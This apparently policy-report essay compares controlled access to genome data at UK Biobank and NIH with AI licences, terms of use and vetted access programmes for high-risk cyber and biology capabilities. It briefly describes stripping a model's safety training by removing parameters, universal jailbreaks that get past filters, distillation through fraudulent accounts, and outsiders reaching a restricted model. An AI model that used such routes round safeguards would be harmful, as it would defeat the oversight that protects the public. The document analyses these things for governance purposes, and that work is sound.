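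GAO notes that the rule exempts work done under a federal grant or contract. Much of the research that uses NIH data falls under that exemption, so NIH's own ban on the six countries restricts it more than the rule does. When an American company sells data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the rule requires a contract that forbids the buyer to resell them to a country of concern. The government has no easier way to control a buyer in, say, Singapore, so even a law with prison terms has to rely on a signed promise to prevent resale.

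### The Five Safes

British providers usually describe their safeguards using the Five Safes, a framework that began with four safes at the Office for National Statistics in 2003. The table compares how HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, defines the safes in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* with how UK Biobank applied them when it opened in 2012.

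| Element | HDR UK's definition | UK Biobank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only trained, accredited researchers have access | It vetted researchers |
| Safe projects | The use is appropriate, ethical and beneficial to the public | It approved only health research in the public interest |
| Safe data | The provider minimises the data and removes direct identifiers | It de-identified records |
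| Safe settings | Researchers work in secure, controlled environments | Institutions signed an MTA with strict security terms |
| Safe outputs | Someone checks results before release | It reviewed publications |

UK Biobank could therefore say it followed the Five Safes, although it relied on a contract to make the setting safe and checked only the outputs that researchers chose to publish. Its committee explains that today's platforms did not exist in 2012. That is largely true for data on this scale, but the Office for National Statistics had been letting researchers analyse confidential records in its own controlled laboratory since 2004, so the idea was familiar.

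The Department of Health and Social Care's 2026 guidance sets out how the department expects holders of human genomic data it funds to decide who gets access. It also refers them to existing cyber and personnel security requirements and sets out issues to consider when applicants are abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the safeguards as secure data environments, controls on international access and measures based on the Five Safes. A secure data environment is a hosted platform that meets official standards, so under this guidance a signed contract should no longer count as a safe setting.

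Guidance has no penalties of its own, but UK Biobank has a stronger reason to comply with it, since NHS England and other bodies can withhold the health records that make its collection valuable. Inoue argues that technical safeguards must be linked to institutions' accountability for what happens to the data afterwards, and the April listings support this. UK Biobank's platform kept logs, but UK Biobank started reading the archived ones only after a stranger wrote in.

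Tighter control could hinder research. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk "would throttle the science", and thought UK Biobank had avoided that. The expert clearly admires UK Biobank, and said this before researchers spent the summer locked out.

### Why the records cannot settle it

Comparing violation counts before and after a provider adopts a platform can be misleading, as it is at UK Biobank. No listings are known from the 12 years when researchers could download nearly everything, and three appeared within two years of the move to the platform. This doesn't show that the platform caused them. A sale of an old copy in 2019 might never have come to light, and the platform had no output check.

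UK Biobank believes the data in the 2026 listings came from the platform, but the project at the Second Xiangya Hospital also held records it had downloaded in earlier years, so the seller could have used an old copy.

Comparisons between providers are also weak evidence of whether promises or limits prevent more misuse, because All of Us, dbGaP and UK Biobank differ in their rules, their users and how hard they look for breaches. The applicants put off by strict controls may be the careless ones, or just those with the least money.

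UK Biobank could learn more from its phased reopening by admitting compliant institutions in random order, then comparing the questions, complaints and blocked files of those using a new control with those of institutions still waiting for it. It could also test its file check by submitting 100 files of invented participants' data disguised as results. If the check stopped 90, its true detection rate for such files would probably be between 83% and 94%. People selling data may be more inventive than whoever makes the test files, so UK Biobank would also benefit from paying outsiders to try to get files past the check.

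## Licences and terms of use for AI models

Data providers can vet their applicants. AI developers that serve the general public also rely on contracts, but they usually know little more about a user than an email address and perhaps a payment card. Developers of hosted models publish terms of service, which users accept by opening an account or, on some sites, by using the model. Developers of open-weight models attach a licence that permits use on certain conditions.

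### What users promise

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares the terms of eight developers. The terms share many bans, such as those on illegal activity, impersonating real people, harming children, and giving medical, legal or financial advice without a professional's supervision. Most developers also ban customers from using a model to build a competing one.

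The licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model that Meta released in September 2024, does not allow users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". OpenAI's terms of March 2023 did not allow users of its hosted models to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

A developer that hosts its model can enforce such terms by closing accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. Meta has no account to close when somebody runs Llama on their own computer, and it can't see what they do with it. Researchers have shown that removing about 3% of a model's parameters can be enough to strip out its safety training. The Llama clause therefore forbids something that users can do at home with almost no chance of Meta noticing.

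Developers don't always back their terms with technical limits either. Henderson and Lemley found that models gave medical, legal and financial advice even though the terms restricted it, so in practice the restriction depended only on users keeping their promise.

Suppliers also commonly reserve the right to change their terms at any time, according to Newman and Sawicki (2026) in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. Newman and Sawicki worry that developers will use the fine print to settle questions that courts and legislatures are still debating, such as who is liable when a model's output infringes copyright.

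### Licence drift

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on compliance. It traces licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and from models to the software that uses them. The study uses details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, collected in April 2025 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

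They then chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them. They checked that each program ran the model and did not just name it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. A scanning program identified the licences in each repository, and the researchers compared them with the models' licences.

Researchers found licence conflicts in 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences, which usually restrict use, led to a repository with the same kind of licence. For models with non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%. Nearly all the rest led to repositories with permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with the code.

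These figures depend heavily on what counts as a conflict, so they may overstate how often people disobey the terms. Suppose a student writes a program that uses Llama to summarise emails, and posts it on GitHub under a permissive licence. That licence does not cover Llama itself, and anyone who runs the program will normally download Llama from its own page, with Meta's terms attached. Jewitt and colleagues still count this as a conflict, because AI-specific licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, and the student left them out.

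At least 86% of the conflicts are of this sort, involving AI-specific licences. Without them, at most 5% of all links would be in conflict. When the researchers applied the European Union's compatibility rules, which were designed for ordinary software, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of links.

The scanner also recorded about 514,000 licences in the 136,375 repositories, or nearly four each. Many of these probably came with code the authors had copied from other people, so they are weak evidence of how the authors regarded the model.

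The study did not check what the programs did, so it did not measure misuse. It does show that developers rarely pass on a model's restrictions when they build on it. A company that builds on the student's program may never learn that Meta forbids some uses, in which case the rule can't deter it. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and repositories, so most of them look like neglect rather than defiance.

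Datasets have a similar problem. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, of Princeton University, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images used to train systems that recognise faces or people. The creators of two, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them in 2019 after criticism that they had gathered the images without people's consent. But copies and modified versions stayed in circulation, and researchers then published hundreds of papers based on withdrawn datasets, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Models trained on data offered only for non-commercial research were also distributed under licences that allowed commercial use. The creators had not tracked who held the files they published, so they could not send reminders to institutions with old copies, as UK Biobank does.

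### The LLaMA leak and the Chinese military

Meta tried something close to controlled access with its first LLaMA model. In February 2023 it offered the parameters to researchers who applied, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies of the leaked model, including one to GitHub on 20 March. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial use. The leak permanently ended Meta's control over the first model, and no one is publicly known to have been penalised for it.

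Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had published papers describing how they adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back, and neither a ban nor a lawsuit would have been much of a threat to the researchers.

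The researchers evidently saw no reason to hide what they had done. Pesta and his colleagues, by contrast, discussed how to disguise their plans from NIH, because it could refuse their next request.

### Training on rivals' outputs

The largest known dispute over hosted models concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

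In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of violating its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). If there were 20,000 accounts, each would have produced at least 800 exchanges on average. Closing one account would then cost the company behind it about the price of a new subscription, a trivial penalty for a developer trying to catch up with a rival.

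In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge on a larger scale. Their advisory lists which American models each of six Chinese companies targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies violated the developers' terms by gaining unauthorised access through multiple routes. They also accused Chinese companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams, Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

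China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that a commerce ministry spokesperson said the claims had no legal basis, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the United States was applying a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

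The charge of a double standard is partly justified. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a small model called Alpaca partly from the answers of an OpenAI model. Many others did much the same, and no government called it an attack. American developers also trained their own models on web pages without the owners' agreement. But the ministry's defence of distillation does not address the allegation about fake accounts, and a company that lies about its identity to get round a block does something worse than training on text it obtained openly.

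Outsiders can't easily check the allegation, because the developers hold the logs of what their users did. Still, the logs allowed Anthropic to count the exchanges, a big advantage over Meta, which could not count the copies of LLaMA in 2023.

### The case that the terms are unenforceable

Henderson and Lemley argue that American courts would probably refuse to enforce many of these terms. They start from how software licences normally work. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, and a licence grants that permission on conditions. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission and becomes an infringer. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to anything, which makes it much stronger than a contract.

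Developers probably have no copyright in what their models write, because the US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author. Most developers claim no copyright and assign any rights they have to the user.

Henderson and Lemley think that copyright does not protect the parameters either. Training sets billions of numbers without a person choosing each one, and copyright also excludes purely functional things. The most serious objection is that the machine code of an ordinary program has copyright although hardly anyone can read it. They reply that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the parameters. This seems right, but it relies on analogy, and a judge impressed by the cost and skill of training a model might disagree.

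The developer's other property gives it little help. It usually doesn't own the training data, and the United States has no separate right that protects databases. It probably owns the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software with someone else's.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. People regularly upload copies of open-weight models with the licence changed or missing, and anyone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms. Similarly, a user can post a model's answers online, and a competitor who finds them there can train on them freely.

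Even a user who agreed to the terms may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract claims arise under state law. Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides them. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago held, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only its parties. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website for song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts. He thought that X was trying to create its own private copyright system.

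A ban on training competing models is the term most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it controls copying and also restricts competition. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on harmful uses more likely to survive one. A rule against impersonating people or writing malicious code protects the public and has little to do with copying.

They doubt that other laws would fill the gap. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main US law against hacking, which no longer covers people who have lawful access to a computer but use it for a forbidden purpose. They also point out that developers have a reason not to sue. Developers collect training data from other people's sites, so a ruling that website terms bind everybody who collects data from a site could hurt them more than it helped.

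### How far the argument reaches

Most of these objections would not help a scientist who breaks a data use agreement. A university's signing official knowingly accepts the terms, the provider can prove it, and the agreement protects participants' privacy. Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between sophisticated parties, and thought state privacy laws should still apply. UK Biobank's agreement falls under English law in any case.

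However, the argument could weaken the copyright notices that UK Biobank sends to GitHub. Copyright does not protect facts about patients, and a table of them may involve too little creativity for copyright to protect it either. A person who contested a notice might therefore have a decent case, although most people who uploaded records by accident presumably would not want to contest one.

Other scholars consider online terms stronger. *Putting GenAI on Notice* argues that if an AI company's program copies a page with terms that prohibit collecting the website's content, the company has actual notice of those terms and the website can sue for breach of contract. A court could agree that a contract exists and still hold that copyright law overrides the claim. The argument would also help publishers against AI developers more than it would help the developers.

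McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, starts from much the same premise as Henderson and Lemley, that under public law nobody owns what a model learns, but observes that AI vendors have used contracts to control it anyway. These terms may work without a lawsuit, as contracts did for the businesses Macaulay interviewed. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may obey doubtful terms to avoid expensive litigation, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not enforce. One Google researcher reportedly resigned because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's output.

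They regard this influence as a mixed blessing, because the people who take the terms seriously are mostly those who were unlikely to do harm. Midjourney, which makes a hosted image generator, once threatened in its terms to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers testing whether its model produced infringing images complained, and the company removed the threat. Security researchers who want to test the safety measures in Llama 3.2 face a similar problem, because the clause against circumventing them has no exception for good-faith research.

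The argument is also weakest where a developer that hosts its model has already blocked a user. Henderson and Lemley concede that closing accounts works without a court, and that a developer would have better-tested claims against anyone who gets round a login. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant of the claims Anthropic could bring, also treats explicitly banned users as a separate case. The accusations against the Chinese companies involve fraudulent accounts, so they would support a stronger lawsuit than an ordinary customer's breach of the competition clause. However, these companies are in China, which may explain why Anthropic publicised its complaint instead of suing.

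### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no case has turned up in which an AI developer persuaded a court to enforce a use restriction against a user. Henderson and Lemley knew of none in 2024, although developers had had obvious opportunities to sue. Thousands of people had used open-weight image generators to make sexual images of real people without consent, which the licences generally prohibit, and no developer had sued them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites offering such images.

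The closest case came in December 2024, when Microsoft sued a group accused of using stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's models on its cloud service and produce harmful images. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. But Microsoft relied mainly on laws against hacking, racketeering and circumventing technical protections. The case shows that a provider can act against alleged intruders, but it offers little evidence about customers who break the terms they agreed to.

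Contracts that restrict the use of data have been tested more. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Fastcase later accused Alexi of using the data beyond what the licence allowed, ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. Alexi answered that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data in its AI product, and in December 2025 asked the court to restore the earlier position while the case continued. Fastcase had a named customer, a negotiated licence and a commercial loss to complain about, all of which a developer typically lacks when its model helps a stranger write a fraudulent email.

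Anthropic's restrictions on how the US government could use its models also led to litigation in 2026. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) reports that the court intervened on administrative law grounds, so the case did not settle whether a customer must obey an AI developer's terms. The article argues that companies' own limits can't withstand sustained pressure from governments and markets, and that legislation should define permissible uses. Henderson and Lemley also prefer legislation, although they accept that contracts can forbid some things that the US Constitution prevents Congress from banning, such as certain hate speech.

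### Models trained on controlled data

Biobank users now train AI models on the data, and UK Biobank's Oversight Committee has warned that such models might reproduce records.

A model could be trained to predict patients' next diagnosis from their month of birth and medical history. When thousands of people have similar histories, the model does well by learning what usually happens to them, but if one volunteer's history is unique, it may do best in training by memorising it. Somebody who then enters that volunteer's month of birth and the date of a major operation might get back the rest of the volunteer's history, as the Guardian's reporter did from a leaked file. Researchers have extracted memorised text, including personal details, from language models, although this is rarely possible for any particular piece of training data.

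NIH has extended its contract with data users to cover generative AI models trained on the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds users that they may not put controlled-access data into public AI tools. It also prohibits them from sharing generative models trained on the data, or the models' parameters. Users need NIH's approval to train such a model, according to WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

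Under this rule, NIH does not have to prove that a particular model has memorised anyone's records. The rule also blocks harmless models, including some that other scientists could have used to study disease without seeing the records. NIH seems to have recognised this drawback, because two months later its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to limit leaks from models while still encouraging innovation.

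The main clauses of UK Biobank's agreement are less clear about whether an institution may keep a trained model, because the model could reasonably count either as data to destroy or as results to keep.

Both providers depend on stopping a model before its release. If a researcher posts one on Hugging Face, the people who download it have no contract with NIH or UK Biobank, and by Henderson and Lemley's reasoning, nobody could use US copyright law to get it back. The provider could still punish the researcher if it knew where the model came from.

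UK Biobank holds the original records, so it could test whether a suspect model was trained on them. It could give the model the first half of several hundred real histories and check whether the model completes them more accurately than histories of similar people who were not in the data. A clear difference would suggest that it was trained on the records. If the model reproduced any participant codes unique to one project, UK Biobank might even identify that project.

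Deletion would be harder to enforce. A university can erase a file, but if a team has already used a model trained on the records as the starting point for a larger one, removing the records' influence with certainty would probably require retraining the larger model without them.

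## Vetted access to high-risk AI capabilities

For a few capabilities, developers of hosted models now check a user's identity and purpose before granting access, and the user or the user's organisation must accept an agreement in addition to the terms of service. Most of these vetted access programmes date from 2026, and they are the nearest thing in AI to controlled access to genome data.

### What developers hold back

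High-risk AI capabilities are those that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

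Attackers can use such a flaw to break in until the software's owner repairs it. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to defenders: eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards, so defenders had to use their head start quickly. The head start helps only if people install the repairs, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slow part.

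In biology, the fear is that a model could make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen, using much the same knowledge that scientists need to design a vaccine. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also argues that the most advanced AI should give defenders an advantage. But a head start probably helps less in biology than in software, because a software company can issue a fix in days, while OpenAI puts the usual path from a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Vaccines can be ready sooner in an emergency, but not within days.

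Vetted users often get the same model as the public, with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this is true of Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can. Fable will look for flaws in software, but Anthropic's filters pass requests for an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) to a less capable model. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a broad way past the filters, could get much of what vetted users have without signing anything, so strict vetting achieves little if the public version's filters are weak. No tester had found one by June, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that somebody probably would eventually.

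### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An organisation describes its work, accepts an addendum to its contract, and has a government-issued ID and basic company details checked. It may then use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". A stricter version for government work rules out offensive operations and general corporate security.

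OpenAI offers biologists two routes to vetted access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its ordinary models, with approved uses ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, has a separate programme. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI offered the model only to American enterprise customers in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

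Anthropic divided its programme for security work into three tiers in October. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
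| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each with the US government |

Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things. The members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier. The tiers relax only the cybersecurity filters, so someone who borrows a cybersecurity account should get no more help with a pathogen than they would from an ordinary account. This limit is sensible, and genome repositories set a similar one by approving access to one dataset at a time.

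Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate programme for life scientists. The first participants had enrolled by September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply for the newest version.

Anthropic also explains why it might refuse an organisation. It considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. NIH's ban on six countries is based on the same concern about government compulsion. Anthropic doesn't list countries on its page, which lets it weigh each case, but rejected applicants have to guess why they were refused.

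### Proposals for biological tools and data

OpenAI and Anthropic have the money to check their customers, but many specialised biological AI tools come from university laboratories, which have no staff to do this and often publish the whole model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is also aimed at these tools. It proposes that developers sort tools by risk, set criteria for legitimate users, and verify that applicants meet them. It recommends applying the restrictions to the most powerful models and offering tools through interfaces that include oversight.

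When NTI published the framework, it had not yet decided which tools belonged in which tier. It said its next steps were to define the risk tiers and build a platform to show how managed access could work. The platform may be more useful than the tiers, since a five-person laboratory can't run identity checks but could put its tool on a service that does. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, plans something similar for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, with access to both data and AI tools tiered by how easily someone could misuse them.

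A second proposal applies to the biological data that models learn from. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses NTI's framework alongside a policy paper in *Science*, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", which proposes biosecurity data levels that sort data by risk and restrict the riskiest. An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter control of the sensitive biological data that AI developers train on, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

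Restricting data has one advantage over restricting tools because it could reduce what open-weight models can do, and nobody can vet the users of those models once they are public. It would mostly affect new experiments, because it can't recall data that laboratories have already published.

It would also bring back a problem that NIH already has with generative models, because an approved team could train a model on the restricted data and post the model online despite its promise. For the riskiest data, it would probably be wiser to let teams train models only on a hosted platform and to keep the models there.

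### What the developer can check

The terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes are similar enough to take together.

| Term | What the developer can check | What rests on the user's word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, company registration, listings in public registries | Background checks on staff |
| Permitted use | Requests and answers, where it keeps them | Whether the owner of a system agreed to a test; what an experiment is for |
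| No sharing of accounts | Number of approved users; age of access keys | Whether a colleague is using someone's login; where the answers go |
| Reporting | Very little until somebody reports | Nearly everything |
| Audit | Its own logs, and documents it asks for | Security inside the customer's offices |
| Termination | Whether it has switched off the account | Whether the user has kept earlier answers |

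Identity checks are the strongest part of the vetting. Anthropic asks for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie, and prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as a firm's entry in a professional registry. It usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile. These checks would catch someone who invents an employer, but not a real professor who misdescribes his project, as Pesta did.

Permitted use is much harder to verify. Say a tester uploads the code of a hospital's appointment system and asks the model to find a way in. The programme exists for this work if the hospital hired the tester, but otherwise it may be the first step in an attack, and the log could look the same either way. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could also pick a few tests at random each month and ask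 to see the written permission. A hospital could confirm that permission in one phone call, whereas UK Biobank cannot as easily confirm that a university has deleted a file.

OpenAI's cyber addendum bans sharing or selling access and makes the customer responsible for all activity under its approved credentials. Anthropic requires applicants for the higher tiers to use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and will extend this to Defense Access on 15 December. A user can share a phone code remotely but has to hand over a physical key, so the requirement should make borrowed logins, which UK Biobank's sellers are said to have used, rarer though not impossible.

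Anthropic enforces some of its security conditions through its developer console. A team's workspace stays inactive until its access keys (strings of characters that let a program use the model) meet the rules. If a customer has more users on a higher tier than it is allowed, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back within the limit. For other conditions, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, the applicant only has to attest that they are in place. NIH similarly takes universities' word that they meet its security standard.

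Both companies' programmes and every data use agreement rely on users to report honestly. OpenAI's biology customers must report misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, the same deadline that NIH and UK Biobank set, and its cyber customers must do so immediately. The biology addendum also has the customer promise to name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, but that person's employer would suffer if they found anything.

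Neither of OpenAI's addenda expressly allows it to inspect a customer's offices, but OpenAI can demand further documents, add conditions or end access at its sole discretion. The customer must also cover any damages OpenAI has to pay to third parties because someone used the customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the cyber addendum removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. A bank would take that liability seriously, but a security firm with ten employees could not pay for a week's shutdown of a hospital group. Once a potential claim exceeds what the firm can pay, a larger one doesn't deter it any further.

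### Outsiders and Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people outside the programme, members of a private online forum, had gained access to Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' summary of the report, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

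Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. No published findings from the investigation have turned up.

The reports rest on one unnamed person and on documents that Bloomberg saw. They are decent evidence that the group got in, particularly as Anthropic did not deny it, but weaker evidence that the group did no harm. People who have used a restricted model without permission have good reason to describe their use as innocent. Anthropic could presumably settle whether the group did harm by checking its logs.

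Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, though this may describe the situation two days earlier. The group apparently used the model for two weeks without anyone stopping it. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the group from the report, though it didn't say so. In the same month, UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that its records were on sale. In both cases, an organisation with logs appears to have learned of the problem from outside.

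There is also no sign that the group's members had agreed to any terms for Mythos, so they did not face whatever penalties a Glasswing partner risked by breaking its promises. The vendor did have something to lose, and a developer can probably do more good by imposing strict terms and closer monitoring on its vendors than by tightening its agreement with a partner like Apple.

### One breach among many users

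A programme with careful users may still have a serious breach if it has enough of them. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of causing one. The chance that a given user doesn't is 0.999, so the chance that none of 100 users does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 90.5%. That leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one breach:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

With 1,000 users the chance is 63%.

The 0.1% is a guess. NIH's records to 2018 imply that about 0.27% of its investigators committed a breach that NIH discovered, but most of those breaches were minor. A firm that tests its customers' security should be more careful than a geneticist, but it may also attract more skilled thieves.

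The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on what counts as a user. After its June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations, which gives an 18% chance if each has a 0.1% risk. If each organisation filled the 25 places that the top tier allows, there would be 5,000 people, and the same risk per person would give a chance of over 99%. The chance also depends on the period considered. If 0.1% is the risk per year, 100 users have a 26% chance of at least one breach in three years.

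The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, so that one user's breach makes another's no more likely. This is doubtful, because users of the same programme may rely on the same vendor or identity check, and a single trick that defeats the filters would work for all of them. If the only danger were a shared flaw with a 0.1% chance of exposing all 1,000 accounts at once, the chance of any breach would be 0.1% rather than 63%. The average number of breached accounts would still be one, but if the flaw were exploited, the developer's staff would have to deal with 1,000 breaches at the same time.

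Vetting could make more difference if a few users account for most of the risk. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 users would never cause a breach and the other ten each have a 10% chance of causing one. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one breach is 65%, almost the same as when all users carry equal risk. But a check that kept out five of the ten would cut the chance to 41%, and one that kept out all ten would remove it. If the risk is spread evenly, as it would be if it came mainly from stolen laptops, refusing applicants reduces it only by making the programme smaller.

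Expanding access probably raises the rate of serious breaches as well as their number. The first members of Glasswing were some of the largest technology companies in the world, with large security departments. Later members will on average have fewer people to guard their accounts. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. To keep the chance of any serious breach among 100,000 users to at most 10%, each user's chance would have to be no more than about one in a million, and no vetting procedure could show that an applicant meets that standard.

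Monitoring can limit the harm done by users who pass vetting. If a developer noticed nine in ten breaches early enough to prevent serious harm, 1,000 monitored users would pose no more risk than 100 unmonitored ones. So a developer that wants to admit more defenders should put much of its effort into reviewing logs.

### How far the comparison with genome data holds

Unlike a provider of genome data that universities download, the developer of a hosted model can record everything users ask and cut them off. By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. UK Biobank had no record of what researchers did with their own copies of its data.

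The record still has gaps. If an attack comes to light three months later, logs kept for thirty days will be gone unless something in them had already raised an alarm. Some customers exempt from data retention can also use the cybersecurity programme without leaving a record. Anthropic is introducing a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on data that the customer stores, and the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, and a bank has a reason to look into odd behaviour by its own staff. But if the customer is misusing the model, or would rather not know about misuse, the arrangement has the same weakness as the yearly reports that geneticists write about themselves.

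A developer can switch off a model quickly. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. UK Biobank, by comparison, is still waiting for hundreds of institutions to confirm that they have deleted old files.

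A developer can shut off a model for everyone more easily than it can find and suspend the users who misuse it. The group in April went on using Mythos because nobody had identified it, and a developer can't suspend an account that it believes to be legitimate. A total shutdown also cuts off people who did nothing wrong, as UK Biobank's closure did. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported the models' return on 3 July, three weeks later, and access to Mythos came back only for a set of American organisations at first. Switching off a model also doesn't remove a working exploit that a user has already saved, just as closing a database doesn't recover records that a researcher has already exported.

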